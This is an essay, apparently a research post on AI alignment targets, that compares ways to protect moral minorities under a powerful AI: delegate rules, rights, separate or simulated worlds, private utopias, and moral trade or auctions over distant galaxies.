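Cederborg has suggested a possible rule for the parliament of delegates. It would count a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's welfare or Steve would approve of counting it. He offered this as an example to explore and did not work out the details.

The rule handles simple malice well, because people who want to hurt Steve aren't concerned for his welfare and he wouldn't approve of counting their wish. The rule has more trouble with paternalism. A missionary who wants to ban Steve's religion may sincerely believe he is saving Steve from hell, in which case his wish would count. If everyone else thought Dave was ruining his joints by cracking his knuckles, their wish to change him would count too.

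The philosopher Joel Feinberg took nearly the opposite approach. In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) analyses Feinberg's view as ruling out a person's own good as a reason to limit that person's liberty. Cederborg could similarly drop concern for welfare from his rule and keep only approval. The AI could still rescue Steve when he was unconscious, because he would presumably approve. But an AI that predicts Steve's better-informed wishes could also decide that he "would approve" of something he now rejects.

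Shared resources raise a different problem when people disagree about how to use them, which nobody does in the Dave example. Suppose most people want to use a piece of land for a church, and Steve wants it for a temple. If their wish counts as a preference about Steve, he can block it, and they can presumably block his plan for the same reason, so nobody can use the land. If it counts only as a preference about the land, the rule doesn't protect Steve, and people who want to hurt him could ask for a water system that serves every plot except his, without mentioning him.

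The rule also doesn't settle disputes about how parents treat their children. Suppose a mother wants her son to go through a painful religious rite because she thinks it will save him, and her neighbours want to stop her because they think it will harm him. Both preferences express concern for the boy's welfare, so both count, and the rule provides no way to choose between them. His approval is little help if he is four. The AI could predict what he would think as an adult, but he may be grateful for the rite if he grows up in the religion and horrified by it if he doesn't.

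Perhaps Steve should still have some influence over preferences about him, but these cases show that someone has to decide what counts as welfare, which preferences are about Steve and who speaks for a child. People who disagree about religion will often disagree about these questions too.

### Replies to Cederborg

One reader of Cederborg's forum post agreed that analysing such designs early was a good idea, but doubted that anyone would use them for the first highly capable AI systems. The reader argued that an AI that follows instructions would be easier to build, and that its builders would rather have it pursue their own goals than everyone's.

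Cederborg replied that an instruction-following AI could be a step towards one that acts for a whole group. The Arbital entry on CEV assumes that a more limited AI will come first. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, which he wrote with Chi, adds that people who controlled a limited AI might still be in a hurry. For example, a coalition of governments might launch a more powerful system before an election could break it up. If a global electorate were in charge, a shrinking majority might act before it lost power, which is particularly worrying for minorities.

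Like Baum, they doubt that people could leave the choice of design to an AI, because its builders might already have chosen, without realising it, how to combine people's wishes.

The reader agreed with nearly all of Cederborg's reply, but not with his suggestion that governments might pause AI development. The reader's prediction about the first systems seems plausible, but it isn't very reassuring for Dave, because an AI that follows its builders' instructions gives him no more influence than one that follows the group.

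Another reader guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture for heretics after reflection, and asked why designers shouldn't exclude fanatics or aim for what is objectively good. The reader also acknowledged that building in a particular morality makes agreement harder and might lead to a war over the AI's goal. Cederborg answered that even without fanatics, the AI would take its preferences about Steve from billions of people Steve couldn't influence, and something could go wrong that nobody had foreseen. That is true, but the danger would surely be smaller if nobody wanted to hurt anyone.

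A third suggestion was to let people erase all knowledge of themselves from others' minds, and to forbid any outcome that included someone without their consent. Cederborg replied that the fanatics in his example want all heretics punished on principle, so forgetting particular heretics wouldn't change their demand. Consenting to an outcome as a whole is also weak protection if the only alternative is death. Dave might let the AI change his personality to avoid dying.

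Cederborg says that this kind of influence is necessary but far from sufficient for a safe design, and that it will often be unclear whether a proposal provides it. His requirement is therefore more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them.

### The example with rights

In the 100-person example, a right to the custom settles the first decision. The custom continues, and each of the 75 loses 1 point. The size of the minority mattered when adding up points, but a right would protect even one person practising the custom alone.

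The version with cruel farms is harder. If the right to be left alone covers farming, it protects the 75 and the cruelty continues. If the animals have rights, the farms have to close, whatever anyone prefers.

Rights to be left alone don't settle how to use the 100 distant units. None of the 100 people will experience the results, so by Dworkin's definition all their preferences about the units are external, and excluding external preferences leaves nothing to count. Cederborg's rule would count all these preferences, because they aren't about any of the 100 people, but it includes no method for combining them. If the majority decides, purpose A gets all 100 units. Each of the 75 then has 99 points and each of the 25 has zero. The 25 do much better than under majority rule alone, where they get minus 10, but purpose B still gets nothing.

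If the 25 can give up their right, they may be able to exchange it for distant units. As in Kosoy's second stage, no deal is possible with the original numbers. But if the custom reduced the score of each of the 75 by 50 points, then under Nash's solution the custom would be banned and 20 units would be transferred to purpose B. Each of the 75 would have 80 points instead of 50, and each of the 25 would have 10 instead of zero. The right gives the minority something to offer, which it lacked when the majority could decide everything. It also gives people a reason to take up customs their neighbours hate, so that the neighbours will give them units to stop.

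All 25 would have to agree to this deal, because each of the 75 loses the full 50 points if even one person practises the custom. A single believer could therefore block it, out of faith or to get a better price. The 25 could instead vote among themselves, but then 24 of them could sell the religious practice of the one who refused.

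## The case for a separate world for each person or group

Voting, bargaining and selling a right all leave the two groups sharing a society. If the 75 and the 25 could live apart, each under its own rules, they might not have to settle their disagreement. Philosophers have defended versions of this idea for half a century, and some writers on AI think a powerful enough system could give every person a world of their own.

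### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, proposes a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and live in it with the people you have imagined. Those people have the same power, so any of them who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and move there. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an *association*, and one that some people are not free to leave an *east-berlin*. An association is *stable* if nobody in it can imagine another lasting one they would prefer.

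The only right this model requires is the right to leave, which protects people without any vote. Suppose you imagine a kingdom of 100 people in which you are the absolute monarch and the other 99 serve you. The 99 can imagine the same kingdom without you, move there and keep everything they used to give you. An association is unstable if some of its members would do better on their own. Nozick argues that worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers, so each person could get terms that match what they contribute.

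Nozick admits that real communities are different. People can't create the neighbours they want, so a rare way of life may not attract enough members to survive. Communities interfere with each other. Finding out about other places and moving there takes time and money, and some communities may keep their members ignorant to stop them leaving. He still recommends the nearest practical equivalent, which he calls the *framework*: a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them, and leave when they like.

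One of his reasons is that people are too different for a single way of life to suit them all. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Yogi Berra and several dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for each of them. He adds that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could design it in advance, so people would have to find it by trying out many communities and leaving the bad ones.

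Communities inside the framework can be much stricter than the framework. Their members may agree to limit which books circulate or what kinds of sex are allowed, although Nozick denies that a state may impose such rules. The 25 could therefore keep their custom while the 75 forbid it among themselves.

The 75 couldn't forbid the custom everywhere. Nozick calls people who would force everyone into one kind of community "imperialistic" utopians, and he accepts that they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that restraining them isn't arbitrary, because everyone's preferences about their own community can be satisfied at the same time, while preferences about other people's communities often conflict. An imperialist can still live in a community run entirely on his own principles, as long as he doesn't force them on outsiders.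 Like Dworkin's filter, Bader's distinction excludes a reformer's objection to cruel farms along with the 75's dislike of the custom.

### Kukathas's archipelago

In *The liberal archipelago*, the political theorist Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that the title compares a liberal society to the sea and its associations to islands. The people on each island set and enforce its rules, and anyone who won't comply has to leave. The society as a whole is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if life on a particular island is thoroughly illiberal.

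Norton points out that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom. A strict religious group can use it to live by its conscience, even if its members never chose their beliefs. The 25 wouldn't have to persuade anyone that their custom was good, or even that it respected individual liberty.

Kukathas also describes a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy with one authority at the top. Such a society appeals to a minority that distrusts central power, but it's harder to arrange if one AI is much stronger than everyone else.

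### A simulated universe for each person

Islands still share one planet, so land is limited and neighbours can see each other. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes removing these limits by moving people into virtual worlds. He divides the problem of aligning an AI with human values into three parts: learning what each person wants, combining everyone's values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes somebody will solve the first part and doesn't address how to encode values in a computer. His proposal is meant to avoid the second part, which he considers the hardest.

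Each person would get an *individual simulated universe*, which a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting to fit that person's values. Because no universe has to suit more than one person, the AI never has to merge different people's values. Yampolskiy describes this as catering to the world's smallest minority, the individual. He expects simulations to become so realistic that users would have no way to test whether their surroundings were synthetic. A user could live as a king, a slave, a villain or the only selfish person in an altruistic universe. People might enter as digital copies of their minds, or keep their biological bodies and leave robots to look after them.

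He lists several other benefits. Nobody has to compromise, even on small details. People could use an "undo button" to reverse experiences they regret. If the AI running one universe fails, it harms only that universe. People could also visit each other's universes or share one, though the universe would then fit each person slightly less well, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option.

The limits he lists are serious. People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, or the physical world that runs them. Some system has to act as an operating system for all the universes and divide resources among them. Living in a "fake" world might damage people's mental health, so he suggests using technology to make them forget it isn't real. Measuring whether a universe suits its owner is also hard, and the measures are easy to abuse.

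His starting assumption is a large one, and *Metaverse*, the journal version of the paper, keeps it. Yampolskiy himself quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word common wishes so precisely that nothing could go wrong. The wish specifies how fast the body heals, how many days of illness are allowed each year and what to say to die. He thinks the wish would probably still lead to undesirable situations.

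Yampolskiy concludes that personal universes are better for everyone except people who want other people's universes to suit their occupants less well. That exception includes people who want to reform how others treat animals, as well as spiteful people.

### Private utopias as a minimum

Kosoy, who proposed bargaining in two stages, argues that if an AI combines people's values in a reasonable way, the result should be at least as good for each person as a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants. The AI can create any number of people to live in each utopia, but nobody may simulate an existing person without that person's consent.

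She thinks people could improve on complete separation by making deals. But she thinks it would be close to the best possible future for most individuals, because they don't care much about what happens far away, even if they sometimes claim to. Her example is a majority that finds gay sex disgusting and doesn't want it to happen anywhere. She would rather accept distant things she disapproves of than let other people control her life.

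Many members of minorities would probably also choose a separate world. The idea is less attractive to people whose deepest values concern others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated it with Kosoy online, also worried that private utopias might waste most of the future's resources.

### Status and company

Dai doubted that isolated utopias would work, because people spend so much of their lives competing for status, as individuals and as groups. Kosoy replied that nobody has to be alone, since people can share a utopia with friends or fill it with new people.

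This answers the question of company well, though perhaps not for a very small faith. A congregation that loses half its members could ask the AI to create replacements, but a believer might doubt that people an AI created to share his religion would make a real congregation.

Status is harder to supply because it depends on comparison. Nozick describes a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else there sinks one. He thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a great professional, comes along. A private world could provide a certain kind of status by keeping West away. But suppose ten runners each want to be the fastest of the ten. In a shared world, nine will be disappointed. In separate worlds, each could beat nine rivals created to lose, 90 in all, but none would have beaten the people they wanted to beat.

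Nozick thought nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" surrounded by inferior admirers, because people get more out of living with equals who have different talents. That seems too optimistic, since some people would surely choose the admirers.

His better suggestion is that a society can reduce painful comparisons by having many ideas of success, so that more people find something they do well. Separate communities could help. A gifted scholar of an obscure scripture may have low status in a city that admires athletes but high status on an island that admires scholars.

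### People created for someone else's world

Dai also asked what would stop people from simulating their enemies and punishing them, or creating a crowd of low-status people to lord over. Kosoy answered that the consent rule protects existing people but allows the crowd. She agreed that this could be bad, but said she would still prefer it to a future in which an AI turned everything into paperclips. Almost anything is better than that, so her reply doesn't show that the design is good. The rule about copies would also need to define what counts as a copy, because someone could ask for a person with his ex-wife's face and voice but a different name and a few different memories.

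A possible solution is to fill private worlds with characters who act like people but feel nothing, as in a video game. Yampolskiy mentions this possibility, which would let a king oppress millions without hurting anyone. However, the AI would need to know which minds have feelings. Some owners would also want subjects who really suffered, and the AI would have to refuse or deceive them.

Nozick noticed a similar gap in his own model. Everyone in it can leave a world, including people whom somebody else imagined. But someone could imagine slaves who want nothing more than to be his slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore added a rule that nobody may design people who, as far as the designer knows, are bound to want the designer's world most or to obey the designer.

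Kosoy's version lacks these protections. Adding them would make private worlds much more humane, but people who leave need resources to live on. Nozick could ignore this problem because his worlds were imaginary and needed no resources. Suppose a man owns one unit of resources and creates 99 people, who all move out. If his unit has to support everyone, each of the 100 gets a hundredth of a unit. If everybody else has to provide a full unit for each newcomer, he can direct 99 extra units towards his own values by creating people who are likely to share them.

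Without such protections, separation can be a disaster for some moral minorities. In Arbital's worst case, 90 per cent of humanity would enjoy creating artificial people and hurting them. Each member of that majority could do this in a private utopia, and the other 10 per cent would have no say.

### Children and dissenters

A right to leave may not be enough to protect people inside an illiberal community. Kukathas's theory relies on freedom to leave an association to protect freedom of conscience. Baccarini and Perhat share that aim, but argue in *Living According to Conscience* (2021) that his theory fails to protect freedom of conscience adequately. In his chapter *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas himself makes the right of exit depend on the character of the group, the society outside it, and the role and status of the person who wants to leave.

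Suppose a woman among the 25 comes to hate the custom and would be 10 points better off living with the 75. If losing her parents and friends would make her 12 points worse off, she will stay. To an outsider, everyone in the community will seem to have chosen to be there. Bader therefore argues that a community's stability doesn't show that it suits its members unless nobody forces them to stay and they would lose nothing by leaving.

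A powerful AI could remove many of the difficulties of leaving a community. It could tell every adult privately about other communities, arrange the journey and have a home ready, but it couldn't make her parents come with her. Nozick suggests that people joining a community could sign a contract entitling them to compensation if it later changes its rules, and they could use the money to leave. He also raises cases with no obvious answer, such as a man whose community paid for his education because he promised to work there, or an offender who wants to leave before his punishment.

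Children have not agreed to join the communities they grow up in. Nozick says that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, but their community may think it vital that they never hear of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. He leaves the problem unsolved. What an AI told children about the outside world would affect which minority values survive. If it told every ten-year-old about the alternatives, some strict communities might die out within a few generations. If it told them nothing, some children who would otherwise have left would never think of leaving.

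People may also agree to give up their ability to leave. Nozick believes that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, and an AI could enforce that contract for a very long time. In Yampolskiy's design, a person who has forgotten that his universe is simulated can't ask to leave it. Yampolskiy suggests asking users for feedback outside the simulation, while they watch a recording of themselves inside it. If the AI did this regularly and restored their memories first, they would at least have repeated chances to change their minds.

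### The authority that enforces the borders

Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. He calls controlling this authority a difficult and important problem, but says he has nothing special to add to the literature on it. Yampolskiy leaves the security of the computers that run the virtual worlds to future work. He quotes the writer Dan Faggella, who imagines a single power ruling the physical world and keeping everyone's computers safe while individual minds are free in virtual worlds.

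This authority has to answer questions that separate worlds were supposed to avoid. Dividing 100 units of resources equally among people gives the group of 75 75 units and the group of 25 the rest, while dividing them equally between communities gives each group 50. The authority also has to decide whether children and created people receive a share, and whether someone who wants a whole galaxy should get more than someone who wants a cottage by a lake.

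Bader accepts that people can choose their community but not the framework itself, which imposes its ideals on anyone who would prefer a different framework. He defends it as compatible with satisfying everybody's preferences about their own community. That defence is much weaker for preferences about resources, because a larger world for one person can mean a smaller one for somebody else.

Defenders of separation can reply that there is far less to agree on. The authority doesn't have to rule on worship, food or sex, and people who would never agree about these things might still accept equal shares and closed borders. Yampolskiy adds that the physical world should be easier to protect once most people, with their complicated preferences, are living elsewhere. He also cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy to run trillions of simulated universes. That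 would be plenty for people with modest needs, but the people in the 100-person example would always want more, because each additional unit is worth as much to them as the first.

The reply is fairly persuasive as long as the authority does only what it is supposed to do. A solid majority that controlled the authority could redraw the borders, and the minority would be less able to resist than a community on a real island, which can fight or sail away. People in a simulated universe can't do much about whoever owns the computer. Kukathas's competing jurisdictions would offer some protection, but only if several independent powers ran the computers.

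### The example by partition

Suppose the authority gives each of the 100 people one distant unit and lets them live with whomever they like. The two groups separate. Purpose A gets 75 units, purpose B gets 25, and the 25 people in the minority keep their custom on their own side of the border. The table compares this result with majority rule.

| Arrangement | Each of the 75 | Each of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
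| Majority rule | 100 | −10 |
| Partition, if the 75 mind the custom wherever it happens | 74 | 25 |
| Partition, if the 75 mind only what happens near them | 75 | 25 |

In the original example, the 75 mind the custom wherever it happens, so moving the 25 away doesn't help them, and they still lose 75 points in total. The loss disappears only if they don't mind what happens out of sight. An AI could spare them the disgust by making them forget that the custom exists, but they wanted it to stop, and it would continue.

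Nozick would leave their loss out of the calculation. He distinguishes a village, where people can't avoid seeing what offends them, from a nation, where they only know that it happens somewhere. He says this knowledge can make people very unhappy but doesn't harm them or violate their rights. Someone who counts every preference will disagree, but a loss of 1 point out of 75 is small and worth accepting to avoid a permanent conflict.

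Partition does much worse when the 75 keep animals in cruel conditions and the 25 object. The farms stay open on the majority's side of the border, so each of the 25 gets 25 points from the distant units and loses 10 because of the farms. Each of the 75 would have lost only 1 point by closing them. The 25 could recover their 10 points by learning not to mind what happens out of sight, but this would not help the animals.

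## The case for trade over distant resources

Partition gives the 25 a quarter of the distant units. That may still be a terrible result for people who want as many galaxies as possible for a moral purpose, and such people are probably much rarer than one in four. With trade, they could get far more than their share if everyone else were free to sell them their own unwanted units.

### Two ways to measure a future

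Kosoy defended private utopias as far better than a universe of paperclips. Wei Dai replied that this comparison means little to a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total wellbeing and so judges an outcome by how close it comes to the best achievable one.

His rough guess was that private utopias lie about midway between paperclips and a real utopia on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 1 unit and a real utopia is worth 10^20. A private utopia would then be worth about 10^10, which is ten billion times as much as paperclips but only one ten-billionth as much as a real utopia. A utilitarian, who measures value on a linear scale, would be nearly as disappointed by a private utopia as by paperclips.

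Kosoy answered that she isn't a utilitarian, that the vast majority of people aren't either, and that perhaps nobody honestly is. She wanted an arrangement that almost everyone could accept and that nobody would start a war or an AI race to improve on. She added that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loves, because it could make happier minds out of their atoms. If most people turned out to be utilitarians, combining their values would produce a universe that suited utilitarians.

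Dai didn't call himself a utilitarian either. He was unsure what his values should be, thought that something close to utilitarianism might be right, and didn't want to discover this only after people had used up the universe on something else. He also asked what would happen if Kosoy turned out to be in a small minority of people with some kind of utilitarian values. Combining everyone's values would then no longer be much comfort to her. But if most people don't care about distant galaxies, they would lose very little by letting a few utilitarians have them.

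### How much a demanding view asks for

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines how much of the best achievable future we would get if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. They measure value with gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than the other future for certain.

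One example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Most people would probably be delighted with it. On a linear view, though, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because there are about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value than almost any others, so even using every galaxy for the second-best thing could lose most of the possible value. They also consider a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has about 3 per cent of the maximum value.

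They find that most plausible moral views are demanding in some way, including many that say value eventually levels off. These views also demand different things. Some environmentalists, for example, would want to keep most of the universe as an eternal nature reserve, which other people would see as an enormous waste. The people who hold any one demanding view are therefore likely to be a small minority, with little hope of winning a vote on how to use the universe.

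These tiny fractions can make a good future sound bleaker than it would be. According to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Kosoy's private utopias could likewise be wonderful to live in and still terribly disappoint a utilitarian.

### When moral trade works

*Moral trade* is an exchange in which people with different moral views each give way where they care less. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares it to coin collecting. A multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar could acquire most of them while owning very little of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can start recycling in return for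 her not littering, and both will think the world has improved.

The gains from trade are largest when groups want different parts of the universe. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are utilitarians, the majority can have the Milky Way and the utilitarians can have the other galaxies. Both groups then get nearly everything they hoped for. Trade could also protect artificial minds, much as bargaining could protect animals, if the majority gives up little by treating them well. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them with little effort and enforcing the contracts.

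Trade works much less well between two linear views that want the same resources. In the 100-person example, neither group has distant units it would gladly sell to the other. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. If Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Two traders might still find a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that satisfies both their views. If one wants people to be happy and the other wants them to be wise, they could create people who are both. But if each controls half the resources, even a perfect hybrid only doubles what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on a hundred different views, which probably doesn't exist.

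Goldstein and Salib object that this treats the total amount of resources as fixed. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, together they could reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. This is a good reason for the 75 and the 25 to cooperate. If cooperation increased the 100 distant units to 120, a 75–25 split would give them 90 and 30. But the minority's share would still be 25%, and a utilitarian with one 10,000th of the universe would still have only one 10,000th of a slightly larger total.

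### An auction for distant galaxies

A rare view could get a far larger share if most people wanted only nearby resources. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in 2026, describes a simple model of this, which it credits to MacAskill. The model has three kinds of people:

- *Bodhisattvas* have the correct moral aims and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds.
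- *Rivals* also want as much of the universe as possible, but for something incompatible, such as untouched space or copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers* have diminishing preferences. They may want a good life in the Milky Way but don't care much about the rest.

Somebody auctions off all the resources in space. The easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while everything further away stays cheap. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide these distant resources between them, so the share of achievable value is

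B / (B + R),

where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. The easygoers don't appear in the formula, however many there are.

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. Among 8 billion people, that is about 800,000 of each, so with trade the bodhisattvas get half the distant universe. Dividing it equally among everyone, without trade, would give them 0.01 per cent, or 5,000 times less.

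If only a few people hold power, there may be no bodhisattvas among them. With p as the proportion of bodhisattvas, q as the proportion of rivals and N as the number of people who hold power, the expected share is

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. In the table, bodhisattvas stay at 1 in 10,000 while rivals become more common.

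| People holding power | Rivals are 1 in 10,000 | Rivals are 1 in 100 | Rivals are 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

If one person runs the world, that person is almost certainly not a bodhisattva. Including more people improves the outcome until the group is likely to contain a bodhisattva or a rival. Adding people after that makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average. When there are many rivals, the improvement stops early and at a low level, so the minority depends much more on having few rivals than on being numerous.

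The most important assumption is that nearly everyone is an easygoer. Forethought considers this somewhat plausible but accepts that people may come to want much more after thinking about their values, satisfying their other wishes or finding new ways to benefit personally from vast resources. *Convergence and Compromise* gives a less hopeful guess that altruists are only about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. A view held by 1 person in 10,000 would then get about a thousandth of the distant resources, as in the last column.

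In the model, bodhisattvas and rivals also have equal wealth on average, and people in power differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen humans do. Forethought points out that members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike. Its estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million, and it warns that the results are very sensitive to such guesses.

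A fourth kind of person, the *destroyer*, would ruin everything if they could, for example by triggering a physical catastrophe that spread across the universe. Giving more people power then eventually does more harm than good, because it raises the chance of including a destroyer. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do this. Based on all its models, it suggests that between 10,000 and a million people in power would be best, though it thinks the true figure is probably higher.

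Even a million people would be about one in 8,000 of those alive now, and excluding everyone else would be a poor way to protect minorities. Forethought explicitly leaves unfairness out of the calculation. In the model, a person with unusual aims matters only because those aims might be correct. A minority can still use the formula without settling who is correct, by counting itself as B and everyone who competes with it as R.

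### Goods that nobody would fund alone

Even if nearly everyone is a rival, people may still agree to contribute to something they all value a little. A *moral public good* is an outcome that many people value for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it personally. Ending factory farming could be one. Each of the 75 might care too little about animals to close only their own farm, but they might all vote to close every farm, because each would give up one farm and see 75 close.

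Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can spend it on something only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, or on something everyone values, such as a civilisation of flourishing people. Each person's utility is

u = x + m × y,

where x is the amount spent on that person's private good, y is the total that everyone spends on the shared good, and m is how much the person values the shared good compared with the private one. Suppose m is 1/1,000.

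Someone acting alone gets 1 point by spending a galaxy on the private good and only a thousandth of a point by spending it on the shared good. Everyone therefore chooses the private good. But if all million people spend their galaxies on the shared good, each of them gets 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 points. In general, N people who each contribute one unit give up 1 point and get m × N points in return, so the deal is worth making only if

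N ≥ 1/m.

Here, at least 1,000 people have to take part.

But each person would do even better by keeping their galaxy while the other 999,999 gave theirs, which would earn them 1,000.999 points instead of 1,000. A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would remove this temptation, but one person could block it by refusing. If 90 per cent were enough, many people would hope that enough others would sign without them. A person could even alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can overcome these problems and thinks government taxation is currently the best approach.

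That can both help and hurt minorities. A government strong enough to tax everyone for the majority's shared goods can make the 25 pay for things they don't care about while funding nothing they value. The 25 could pool what they have left after tax, but the formula sets a minimum group size for that too. With m at 1/1,000, a faith would need about 1,000 members to justify building something together, so one with 400 would be too small.

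Large groups may also prefer goods that only they share. Someone who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as a good that everyone shares would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Cooperation could also fund things that others find appalling, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers. And cooperation won't increase spending on shared goods if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on those goods, however much good the money does. Forethought notes that people today often seem to behave this way.

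### Threats

People who can trade resources to prevent something they hate give others a reason to threaten it. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, he will probably wish she had never been involved. This danger exists even without the random-dictator baseline that troubled Yudkowsky, because Alice needs only the ability to cause harm and a credible way to commit to it.

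Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose a moral view treats suffering as 1,000 times as bad as the same amount of happiness is good. If people used 0.1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats to cause suffering, that would cancel all the good from the other 99.9 per cent. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought isn't confident that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion.

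How well compromise works therefore depends on both the moral view and the threats. If people carry out a small but meaningful number of threats, Forethought thinks a mostly great future is still likely on a view where value levels off, good things can compensate for bad ones, and bad things don't count for much more than good ones. It thinks such a future is unlikely on views that give great weight to suffering. Preventing threats would make compromise work for most views, but linear views would still do badly unless their holders started with a large share of the resources or had few competitors.

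This is a serious weakness for the people in the example who want to close cruel farms. Trade is promising for them because they are willing to pay, but that willingness also makes them the easiest people to extort. If they could get a ban on cruelty, it would protect them better than the freedom to pay others to stop.

### How to divide space at the start

An auction also needs someone to own the resources first, or a rule about who can bid with what. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that if anyone can claim resources in space by getting there first, a few people could end up with almost everything, and most moral views might have no owner to act for them. But giving everyone alive an equal share, with little chance to trade, would give many galaxies to people who had no use for them or would use them for something harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't endorse either rule.

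Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about who gets resources first. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to the people who value them most, and an owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes. If a company still became too powerful, a democracy could break it up.

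Advocates of trade object to common ownership because people who share a resource tend to overuse it and have less reason to develop it. They also object to dividing space equally among everyone, because anyone who wanted to use a large region would have to negotiate with a huge number of owners, any of whom could hold out for a better price. They think clear, individual property rights over medium-sized areas usually work best, even if each area goes to whoever arrives first.

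The objection to common ownership seems sound, especially for a minority that would need the majority's permission to use anything. The objection to equal shares is weaker. Goldstein and Salib themselves expect AI to make contracts much cheaper to negotiate and enforce, and high bargaining costs are the main problem with having many small owners. They cite the idea of a "Coasean singularity", in which bargaining becomes so cheap that people trade their way out of any inefficient arrangement. The main remaining question is then who starts with what, which matters a great deal to a minority. Equal shares that people can freely sell would give every minority something to trade and avoid much of the waste that Moorhouse and MacAskill fear.

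The history of oil is also an imperfect guide. Other fuels can replace oil, but someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with flourishing people has no obvious substitute for a galaxy. Better technology could still help them do more with the galaxies they have.

### Minorities that own little

In a market, the person who "values a resource most" is whoever will pay most for it, and a poor person can't pay much however strongly they feel. The formula B / (B + R) can use headcounts only because the bodhisattvas and their rivals are equally rich on average. If each of the 800,000 bodhisattvas owned a hundredth as much as each rival, their share would fall from a half to about 1 per cent, and if they owned nothing, it would fall to zero. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth can differ from welfare and would use taxes and transfers to correct this, but those depend on the majority's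 votes.

With no rival buyers for distant resources, even a fairly poor minority could do well. Suppose each of the 100 people owns one nearby unit and one distant unit, and the 75 have no use for distant ones. The 25 might buy all 75 of the others' distant units, giving a tenth of a nearby unit for each. Each of the 25 would then give up 0.3 nearby units and gain three distant ones.

Trade protects only values that the majority finds easy to leave alone, so it favours a minority that wants something far away over one that wants to keep its home. A people whose sacred river runs through land where everyone wants to live would have to bid against the easygoers, who have driven up the price of nearby resources.

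Selling early may also be a mistake. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the series, describes a person's utility as

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what they buy for themselves and y is what they buy for altruistic purposes. The value of x is diminishing and the value of y is linear. Once such people have enough for themselves, they will want to spend almost everything else on y. A minority would therefore get the best price before others become rich enough to care about distant galaxies. But a man who sells a galaxy for a better house might bitterly regret it a century later, and his descendants might say that he sold it before he understood what it was worth.

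### Would a majority permit the sale?

The property rights Goldstein and Salib describe protect a buyer only if voters respect those rights. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that majority rule could lead to bans on goods that matter greatly to a minority and very little to everyone else. Many societies already ban most recreational drugs, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future society might ban the most valuable experiences for similar reasons.

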